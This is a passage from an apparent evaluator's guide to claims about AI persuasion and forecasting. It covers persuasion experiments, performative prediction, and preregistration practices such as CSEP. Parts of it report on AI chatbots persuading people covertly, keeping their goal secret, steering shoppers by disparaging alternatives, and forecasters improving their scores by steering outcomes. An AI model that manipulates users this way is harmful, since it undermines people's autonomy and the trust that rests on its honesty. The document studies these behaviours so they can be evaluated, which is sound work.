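The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference, which has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, which allows ratios from about two to well over ten.

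### How much depends on the model, the prompt and the issue

An influence claim about "AI" in general is hard to assess because systems differ so much. The broadest evidence on this comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 British political issues with 76,977 people. The average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9.

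The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic prompt to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average, so a vendor who credits a large effect to psychological profiling should have unusually good evidence. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

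The advice to pack in facts did not hold up for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people on two American issues: a $15 minimum wage, and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They counted the share of people who took the chatbot's side. In their second experiment, from November 2025, the average increases in percentage points were:

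| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least when averaged over both prompts, but GPT-5 did best when left to choose its own approach. These averages are uncertain by several points. GPT-5's drop under the other prompt is probably real, because the older GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment. All four models in the table are now about a year old, so the ranking may have changed, but evaluators still can't assume that a result for one model and prompt applies to another.

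The first experiment also compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots increased support by 20.3 points and a video advert by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots increased support by 13.6 points and an advert by 5.9. The 5.9 figure comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences in the participants, because a technical fault had replaced the advert with a blank page. The adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the chatbots' advantage may therefore come from having more of people's time, and a real campaign would have to persuade people to spend that time.

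How far a chatbot shifts people's views also depends on their existing opinions. Smithsonian Magazine describes experiments before recent elections in which a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters a little over two points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about 10 points. Most Americans have presumably thought less about legalising psychedelics than about Trump, and on that issue the shifts were roughly 10 to 14 points.

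Researchers can therefore get a larger effect by choosing issues on which people are easier to persuade, sometimes for good reasons. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) wanted to know whether telling people about a chatbot's purpose makes it less persuasive. They chose 60 issues on which persuasion had worked relatively well in the 2025 experiments, because they needed an effect that disclosure could weaken. Without disclosure, opinions moved by 12.6 points.

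This is a sensible way to test a disclosure, but quoting 12.6 points as a chatbot's typical persuasive effect repeats the mistake of counting only the successes. The figure is also a simple before-and-after change, with no neutral conversation for comparison, because every participant talked to the persuasive chatbot. The comparison between disclosures is sound because the researchers assigned them at random.

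### Hidden influence

Many of the most alarming claims about AI influence involve a chatbot quietly changing its users' political views while helping them with other things. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from conversations in which the chatbot argued openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment on hidden persuasion with 3,160 people.

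One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

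If the three groups were about the same size, the trial could not reliably distinguish an effect as small as 0.034 from zero. But it was easily large enough to rule out covert persuasion anywhere near as strong as the open conversation.

The gap is most likely due to differences in exposure. If a chatbot waits for its user to mention economic policy, the subject may rarely come up, and even then much of what the chatbot writes will be about whatever the user asked. Covert arguments could still be quite persuasive when people do read them. A system might also raise the subject itself, at the risk that users notice. The experiment covered only one policy, on which people already had a view.

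Even so, it is the best available guide to claims of this kind, and it makes most anecdotes about them nearly worthless. If the true effect is one point, then of every hundred users, about one more ends up on the chatbot's side than would have otherwise. Many more will change their minds over eight weeks for other reasons. To detect a one-point difference with 80% power when opinion is evenly split, without using people's earlier answers, an evaluator would need

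*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

people in each group. One point could still matter. Among 50 million users, it would be half a million people.

An evaluator should also ask what was hidden. In the Reddit experiment, the accounts concealed that they were AI, but the people they replied to had invited strangers to argue with them, so it was closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of stealth. Concealing that a chatbot is AI may not matter much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a prominent AI label made no meaningful difference, partly because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Opinions moved by 13.1 points with the label, but by only about half as much, 6.3 points, when participants were also shown the chatbot's instructions, including the one to keep its goal secret.

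According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models became much more persuasive when researchers told them to argue for a side, but their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect on opinion. So a test showing that a chatbot leans left or right is not evidence that it has shifted its users' opinions in that direction.

Shopping may be an exception to the weak results for covert persuasion. Yamashita (2026), writing for the Japanese site ITmedia News, describes a Princeton study in which people were about three times as likely to choose advertised products when a chatbot steered them, including by subtly disparaging the alternatives. Shoppers use the chatbot to choose a product, so the topic is certain to come up, and few people have firm convictions about products such as kettles. A claim that an AI assistant covertly changed what people bought should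 therefore be taken more seriously than a claim that it covertly changed how they voted.

### From paid surveys to ordinary life

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour. Outside a paid survey, most people would close the chat window. If one in twenty people contacted by a campaign stayed for a conversation that moved them by 12 points, the average effect across everyone contacted would be 0.6 points.

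Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate predates the models that have beaten experts, so the saving may now be larger. But a more persuasive model lowers only part of the cost, because the campaign still has to find people willing to talk to the model.

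Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the effects seen in studies do not carry over to the real world, because nobody has found AI persuading people there. This is a fair challenge to anyone predicting that chatbots will soon decide elections. It is weaker evidence that chatbots have no effect, since an effect of a point or so would be very hard to detect without a large trial.

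Most of the persuasive effect fades. In *The levers of political persuasion*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

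The researchers point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling them what they wanted to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could be real persuasion that wore off, politeness, or some of each. A claim about an election depends on the effect on polling day, so a chat the night before could matter more than a more persuasive one months earlier.

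The contest with experts was entirely in text. In *The AI's Poker Face*, opinions differed significantly between groups after spoken conversations, so AI can persuade people aloud too, but this is not evidence that it would beat a good human speaker. People can't listen to 294 words in under a second, so if the AI's advantage comes mainly from writing more, it should shrink when both sides talk at an ordinary pace. Participants in the text experiments were also strangers to the people persuading them, and a friend or family doctor might have done better than a debating champion.

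People can change what they say without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. They therefore used a different prompt for the donation experiment, instructing the AI to explain what individual gifts achieve. Donations rose at first, but when participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

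Two other experiments found a gap between opinion and action. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The systems could both raise and lower belief. Arguing against a conspiracy had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote, but arguing for one had little effect.

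In the other, people made a donation decision after consulting a chatbot, another person or nobody. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports that participants found the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ among the three groups. This doesn't contradict the Save the Children result, because these chatbots were meant to advise, not to raise money. But it means that a company's survey showing that users find its assistant convincing is no evidence that the assistant changes what they do.

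### A sceptical prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They criticised existing tests because people lose nothing by changing a survey answer and often give to charity without any persuasion.

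A broader version of this prediction, that AI would not beat experts at persuasion at all, would now be wrong, at least for text. The narrower prediction has not been disproved. Participants in the donation experiment gave part of a £1 bonus they had just received to a well-known children's charity, which is hardly acting against their own interests. The debaters also could not paste in prepared answers, as a real team could, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text. A team with a shared library of facts might close some of the gap, since much of it came from the volume of information.

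These experiments give no evidence that AI is less persuasive than humans when the stakes are higher. Researchers have mostly not tested this, because they can't ethically try to talk participants out of their savings. If someone claims that a chatbot talked a particular person out of their savings, the experiments make it plausible that the chatbot argued well, but an evaluator will have to judge from the transcript and bank records whether it caused the loss.

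## Separate prediction from influence when a system does both

Suppose an online shop's AI system predicts which kettle each visitor will buy and puts that kettle at the top of the page. If most visitors buy it, the system's accuracy figure will be the same whether it judged their tastes well or they bought whatever was at the top.

A wrong forecast can be just as hard to interpret. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a model that estimates people's risk of long-term unemployment. People with a high predicted risk are more likely to get a place on a training programme. If the training works, some of them find jobs quickly, and the forecast turns out wrong because it led to the training. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would count these forecasts as errors, even though they helped people find work.

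### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton tells a parable about a healthy bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it come true. He warned that the prophet will then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the beginning. A *self-defeating* forecast makes itself false, as when drivers read that a road is clear and all take it, causing congestion.

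To tell whether a forecast fulfilled itself, an evaluator has to ask what would have happened if people had believed something else. Merton stipulated in his parable that the bank would otherwise have survived, but the answer is less clear for real banks. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviews statistical studies of American bank runs and finds little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed were already different from those that survived. A claim that a forecast came true only because people believed it is therefore also a claim about influence, and it needs evidence too.

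### When a public forecast can still be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on elections both showed that the conclusion doesn't follow.

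Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers the candidate's vote by half a point because some supporters become complacent. If a newspaper publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. If the newspaper allows for its own effect and publishes 56.7%, the candidate loses about 3.3 points and gets 56.7%, as forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why such a number exists. Let *F* be the published forecast and *R*(*F*) the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap *R*(*F*) − *F* is at or above zero when *F* is 0, because the outcome can't be lower than 0, and at or below zero when *F* is 1, because the outcome can't be higher than 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for some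 *F* from 0 to 1.

Finding that number can be difficult. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

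The argument also fails if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid. If the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, the authorities act and prevent it. Otherwise they do nothing and the outbreak happens. No single probability can therefore be right.

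### Performative prediction

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's forecasts don't affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In *performative prediction*, the distribution of outcomes depends on which model people deploy. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that appear after it is deployed, so retraining on those data would not change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each is judged on the data its own deployment produces.

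They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the arithmetic works equally well for a restaurant. Suppose the restaurant fills up on 70% of Fridays if nobody publishes a forecast. An app then starts publishing a probability *q* that it will be full, and diners take a high number as a recommendation. Each 10 points above 50% adds 2 points to the real chance, which becomes

0.7 + 0.2(*q* − 0.5)

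If the app publishes 70%, the restaurant fills up 74% of the time. If the developer retrains on the new data and publishes 74%, the real chance rises to 74.8%. The stable forecast is the one that equals the chance it produces:

*q* = 0.7 + 0.2(*q* − 0.5), so 0.8*q* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.75

| Forecast | Real chance of a full restaurant | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, kept secret | 70% | 0.210 |
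| 70%, published | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, published (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, published (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The app has no more information about the restaurant in the last row than in the first. Its score improves because a fuller restaurant is more predictable. The app gets its best score by publishing an exaggerated forecast of 83%, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The usual proof that honest forecasts score best under such a rule assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

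In general, if the chance is ½ + *μ* + *ε*(*q* − ½), where *q* is the forecast and *ε* is the strength of its influence, the stable forecast is ½ + *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one is ½ + *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). They are the same only if *ε* or *μ* is zero, and if *μ* is zero, both are 50%.

### A good score without foresight

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of scoring well *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, which means moving it somewhere easier to predict. The restaurant app steers only a little. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more extreme example, in which a newspaper's AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes *p*, the real chance becomes

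*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Under this formula, three forecasts match the chance of a run that they produce: 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score does not favour the 10% forecast, under which the bank would probably survive. Publishing 100% raises the real chance of a run to about 95% and gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.054.

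A forecaster could toss a coin for each of 100 identical banks that follow this formula, and publish a 90% chance of a run for heads and 10% for tails. If 50 tosses come up heads, about 45 of those banks will have a run, compared with about 5 of the others. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would be 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting the base rate of 50%, so the Brier skill score would be 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64. The forecaster would have recorded every forecast in advance and left none out, without knowing which banks were in trouble.

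This record would pass the checks on dates, missing attempts and baselines that catch most bad claims. It supports the claim that the forecaster's published forecasts come true, which may be all a depositor needs to know, but not the claim that the forecaster can tell what people would have done without them. If an investor bought the same forecasts privately, they would be no more accurate than a coin toss.

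Influence can also make a forecaster look worse. A newspaper that published 60% for every bank would be just as well calibrated, but would score 0.24. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that public forecasts can match the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation in them.

Steering matters more when more people see a forecast and can act on it. Few people change their plans because of a bot's entry in a forecasting tournament, so steering is a minor worry for results from ForecastBench and Metaculus. It is a much bigger worry when a shop controls its own page, or when a chatbot gives millions of people the same answer about which bank is safe.

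### Do election forecasts change turnout?

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether election forecasts put people off voting. The researchers first showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, in which a candidate who shared their views could be ahead or behind. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, others saw the probability of winning, which is usually much more lopsided, and the rest saw both. People who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected about 56.5%. Those who read the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote.

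In the second study, 1,171 people played a five-round game, each starting with $15. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned players to one of two teams, and a player could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised their team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, supposedly based on a poll of the players. The researchers had actually chosen both numbers at random, so the forecasts contained no information and any effect they had on voting was influence.

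A probability 20 points from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points from 50% reduced it by 6.9. Projected vote share had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because its estimated effect per point was similar (0.13, compared with 0.17 for the probability) and much less precise.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have contributed to Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. Forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. This is possible, but a game in which voting cost $1 is very different from a presidential election. The researchers also found no sign that leading and trailing teams in the game reacted differently, and if both sides stay at home equally, the margin hardly changes. Their argument therefore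 depends on Democrats having seen more of the forecasts or taken them more seriously. They have only survey and media data to support that.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also cite experiments in which telling people by phone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached, but postcards with a similar message had no effect. Given this mixed evidence, a forecaster who gave Clinton a 95% chance can't simply blame the miss on complacent voters.

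Forecasts may also move the market prices that evaluators use as a baseline. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. While the error lasted, Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%. Traders may have been copying the forecast or misreading the same counts. If a system's forecast is public, an evaluator should compare it with the market price just before it was published.

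### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test is a *sealed forecast*, which a third party holds and opens only after the outcome. Nobody who could affect the outcome should see it, including the developer's sales staff and any client who might trade on it. The online shop could do this by recording which kettle it expects each visitor to buy, then showing everyone the ordinary page.

An evaluator who plans to seal a forecast needs to tell the forecaster first. In the restaurant example, the right forecast is 75% if it will be published and 70% if it will be sealed. A system that allows for its forecasts' effect on readers would look slightly inaccurate if the evaluator sealed them without warning.

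*Random disclosure* measures both prediction and influence. The system makes a forecast for every case, and the evaluator publishes a randomly chosen half. The sealed half shows how well the system predicts what people do when they haven't seen the forecast, and the difference in outcomes between the halves shows the effect of publication. Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The coin-tossing forecaster still scores 0.09 on the published half. On the sealed half, its forecasts of 90% score 0.73 and those of 10% score 0.09, for an average of 0.41, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

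Randomising whether a forecast is published works best with many separate cases, and it is impossible for a single war or national election. Because people talk to their neighbours, it is often better to randomise by town than by person. Small effects need large samples. To detect a 3.4-point change in turnout with 80% power, when about half of people vote, an evaluator would need about 3,400 people in each group, or more if whole towns are assigned together.

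An evaluator can also randomise the forecast itself, as the voting game did. Biggs describes a well-known type of school experiment in which researchers pick pupils at random and tell teachers that these pupils have unusually high potential. Under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils later scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the other pupils, so about 63% of them scored above the others' median. Because the pupils were chosen at random, the forecast's apparent success came entirely from its influence.

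Biggs also describes an experiment on a music website in which researchers reversed the popularity ranking. Downloads shifted strongly towards the songs falsely ranked at the top, but the very best songs gradually climbed back, so both ranking and quality affected what people downloaded. Experiments like these require deceiving people, which would be hard to justify for forecasts about someone's health or savings.

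Companies can sometimes learn about influence from their ordinary records, but only if they save the forecast that each person saw. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that even with those records, if a system always gives the same forecast to the same kind of customer, an analyst may be unable to tell the effect of the forecast from the effect of being that kind of customer. Adding a little randomness to the forecasts people see makes the two effects easier to separate.

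A third test uses outcomes that the audience can't affect. Merton's example was Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers publish. For human behaviour, an evaluator can ask about something that has already happened but nobody has reported yet, such as last month's sales at a chain of shops. Grok's date for the attack on Iran was close to this kind of test, since planners had reportedly set the date weeks earlier. Success on such questions is evidence of foresight or good inference, though it may not carry over to behaviour that people can still change.

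When it would be wrong to withhold a forecast, as with a warning of an epidemic, the evaluator can ask for two forecasts, one for what happens if the authorities act and one for what happens if they don't. In the Covid example, the right answers are 0% and 100% respectively, and publishing them makes neither wrong. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the authorities' decision. Each outbreak also tests only one of the two forecasts, so the evaluator needs records of many outbreaks, including some in which the authorities did nothing.

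## Preregister a test that could show the claim false

The records behind an after-the-fact claim are often too incomplete to settle it. If the system should still have the claimed ability, an evaluator can test the system on new cases instead. But an experiment can mislead in the same way as an anecdote, because researchers can try several things and report only the one that worked. Preregistering the test makes this much harder.

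Suppose a company says that its chatbot gets people to exercise more, and a researcher tests this in a randomised trial. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the researcher could get a positive result by changing the plan after seeing the data:

- The outcome. If the trial has ten independent measures, such as steps, weight and gym visits, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.
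- The stopping point. A researcher who runs the usual test after each of five equal batches of participants, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.
- The exclusions. It is easy to find reasons to drop a few participants who "didn't engage properly", and harder to notice that most of them were in the chatbot group and exercised less.
- The hypothesis. If only women over 50 walked more, the paper can present this as what the researcher expected all along.

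People can make all of these changes in good faith, since each tends to look sensible once they have seen the data. They can still make them after preregistering, but readers can then see that the plan changed.

### Evidence that it changes results

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was preregistered, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were preregistered, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

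Of those 25 trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had not declared a main outcome in advance, they could have presented that benefit as the main result, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

This is still a before-and-after comparison of a small number of trials, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve results further, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations (the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, for example), but they don't claim to have shown that registration caused the fall.

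Evidence from psychology is mixed on whether preregistered studies report fewer positive results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared preregistered studies with similar non-preregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies report more null results, although the paper found no such difference. By contrast, Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, mention that parapsychology had a form of preregistration long before mainstream psychology did, and that studies under it reported fewer significant results than ordinary journal articles.

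One possible reason for the difference is that many preregistrations are too vague to constrain anyone. *Steps toward preregistration of research on research integrity* covers 308 studies by people who might be expected to preregister well. Only 58 were preregistered, and of the 56 with further details, 14 gave information on at least five of six key elements of a plan.

A good plan also achieves little if nobody compares it with the finished paper, because registries don't check whether researchers followed it. They don't make researchers publish either. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main results of 84 large trials and found that the results of 10 had never been published. Outsiders can at least see from a public registration that a result is missing. Preregistration also can't fix a design flaw, such as the Reddit experiment's lack of a proper control group.

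### How seismologists test earthquake forecasts

Earthquake prediction has a long history of impressive stories and bitter disputes about them. Seismologists responded by building an institution to test forecasts. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes how this institution, CSEP, grew out of a Californian experiment in which every team had to submit its forecast before the five-year test began on 1 January 2006. By 2018 CSEP was testing over four hundred models and versions at centres on four continents.

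Before each experiment, the participants agree on the region, the magnitudes that count, the source of the earthquake data and the scoring methods. The teams must then specify their forecasts completely, with what Schorlemmer and colleagues call "zero degrees of freedom", so that nobody can later claim a tremor 50 kilometres away was the predicted one.

For daily forecasts in California, the teams handed over code instead of forecasts. Staff at the testing centre installed the code and ran it independently of the people who wrote it (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*). Each forecast started at midnight and used only earlier earthquakes. It gave the expected number of earthquakes for each small range of magnitude in every 0.1-by-0.1-degree cell of a fixed grid. All the models received the same earthquake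 catalogue, which also supplied the outcomes, and nobody updated the models' parameters during the test.

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues published the full results in August 2026 in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. They evaluated 51,625 forecasts from 27 models against 597 earthquakes between 2007 and 2018. They compared 21 of the models with a no-skill baseline, a reference model that gave the same forecast every day based on where earthquakes had happened before. This baseline was demanding because it had beaten other models with unchanging forecasts for 15 years.

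Many of the newer models clearly beat the reference, which is good evidence that they can forecast aftershocks. One older model did worse than the reference in at least three of the six periods. During a swarm of earthquakes in 2012, even the best models had no significant advantage. On the day of the largest earthquake in each of four major sequences, every available model forecast too few earthquakes. A seismologist who was free to choose the region and dates could have used this record to make almost any of the models look excellent or useless.

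CSEP also shows how hard it is to settle everything in advance. Only 2 of the 21 models passed the original test of whether a model forecast the right total number of earthquakes. Twenty passed a second, more realistic test, which allows for the way earthquakes cluster and so accepts a wider range of totals. Bayona and colleagues report both results, but their abstract gives only the better figure, "approximately 95%". Someone who read only the abstract would not know how much the result depended on the choice of test.

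Freezing the code before a test also freezes any mistakes in it. One model produced a long-term earthquake rate about 4,600 times the rate its designers had published, apparently because of a programming error, and it went on producing forecasts for years. An evaluator should do a short trial run to catch such mistakes before the test begins.

### What carries over to AI

An evaluator can copy most of CSEP's rules, under which the developer hands over the system, someone else runs and scores it, and every forecast counts. CSEP also publishes disappointing results. For example, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* that no forecast in the ten-year test adequately reproduced how earthquakes cluster in space.

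Methods for testing earthquake forecasts don't fully carry over to claims about human behaviour. Voters and investors can respond to a forecast, unlike earthquakes, so an evaluator may have to keep forecasts sealed. There is also no catalogue of changed minds or broken promises comparable to seismometer records, which include nearly every earthquake above a certain size. Evaluators can't install or freeze most leading AI models, because these run on their developers' computers. CSEP had the same difficulty with forecasts from outside its centres, because it could not fully check whether the underlying model had changed.

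Predictions of rare events are hard to test in both fields. Schorlemmer and colleagues warn that testing some ideas about large earthquakes in a single region could take centuries. Wars are also rare, so the best available test of a claim that a chatbot can predict their start may be on smaller, more frequent events, such as border clashes or sanctions.

### New proposals for AI experiments

A researcher can try hundreds of versions of an experiment on an AI system in an afternoon. Vaccaro showed the danger of this by testing language models for *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other reasonable choices combined to give 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.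 A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and reported a "consistent" effect.

In Vaccaro's template for preregistering such experiments, researchers state the exact model version, settings and prompts, and the rules for handling refusals and retries. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those pilot runs influenced the hypothesis. Trying several prompts before choosing one is often good practice, but researchers should tell readers about the ones they rejected.

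A dishonest researcher could hide the prompts they tried before preregistering. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to make this hidden searching less useful. The researcher preregisters the whole experiment, including a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs it on the first eligible model released. Researchers outside the developer can't tune their prompts to that model in advance because they can't yet use it.

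The researchers tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to classify each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, so the researchers assumed people had written them all. In the other, models had to pick the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher who claimed some treatment had cut calories on the second day would be wrong.

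The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same combination also gave a false result on the next model to come out. The last row below is a baseline calculated from their published results:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
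|---|---|---|
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| False results that did not recur on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| All valid results that were not false | 174 of 197 (88%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |

For the food diaries, a combination that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next (27% against 24%), so searching gained the researcher almost nothing. For the peer reviews, some of the advantage remained (26% against 12%). The protocol removed much of the benefit of searching, but it can't fix a lax standard of proof. Nearly a quarter of all the food-diary results were false. The researchers calculated that the conventional 5% standard would have required 59% instead of 53%, and only two of the 184 results reached 59%.

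Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had given false results on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Their paper gives a good example of a disclosed departure from a plan. The researchers say in a footnote that GPT-5.4 was not on the preregistered list of earlier models, and that adding it has no bearing on the confirmatory result. In fact, the seven combinations are the ones that gave false results on GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.3 instead leaves five, all of which failed on Grok 4.20. So the change made the result look slightly worse, which readers can check because the researchers disclosed it and published the full results.

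The method also seems to preserve real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected this about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. Someone who preregistered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

This approach is most useful when the data already exist, such as when a company simulates the answers to an old survey. A forecast about the future doesn't need a new model, because nobody can tune a prompt to an outcome that hasn't happened.

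### Proving that nobody changed the plan

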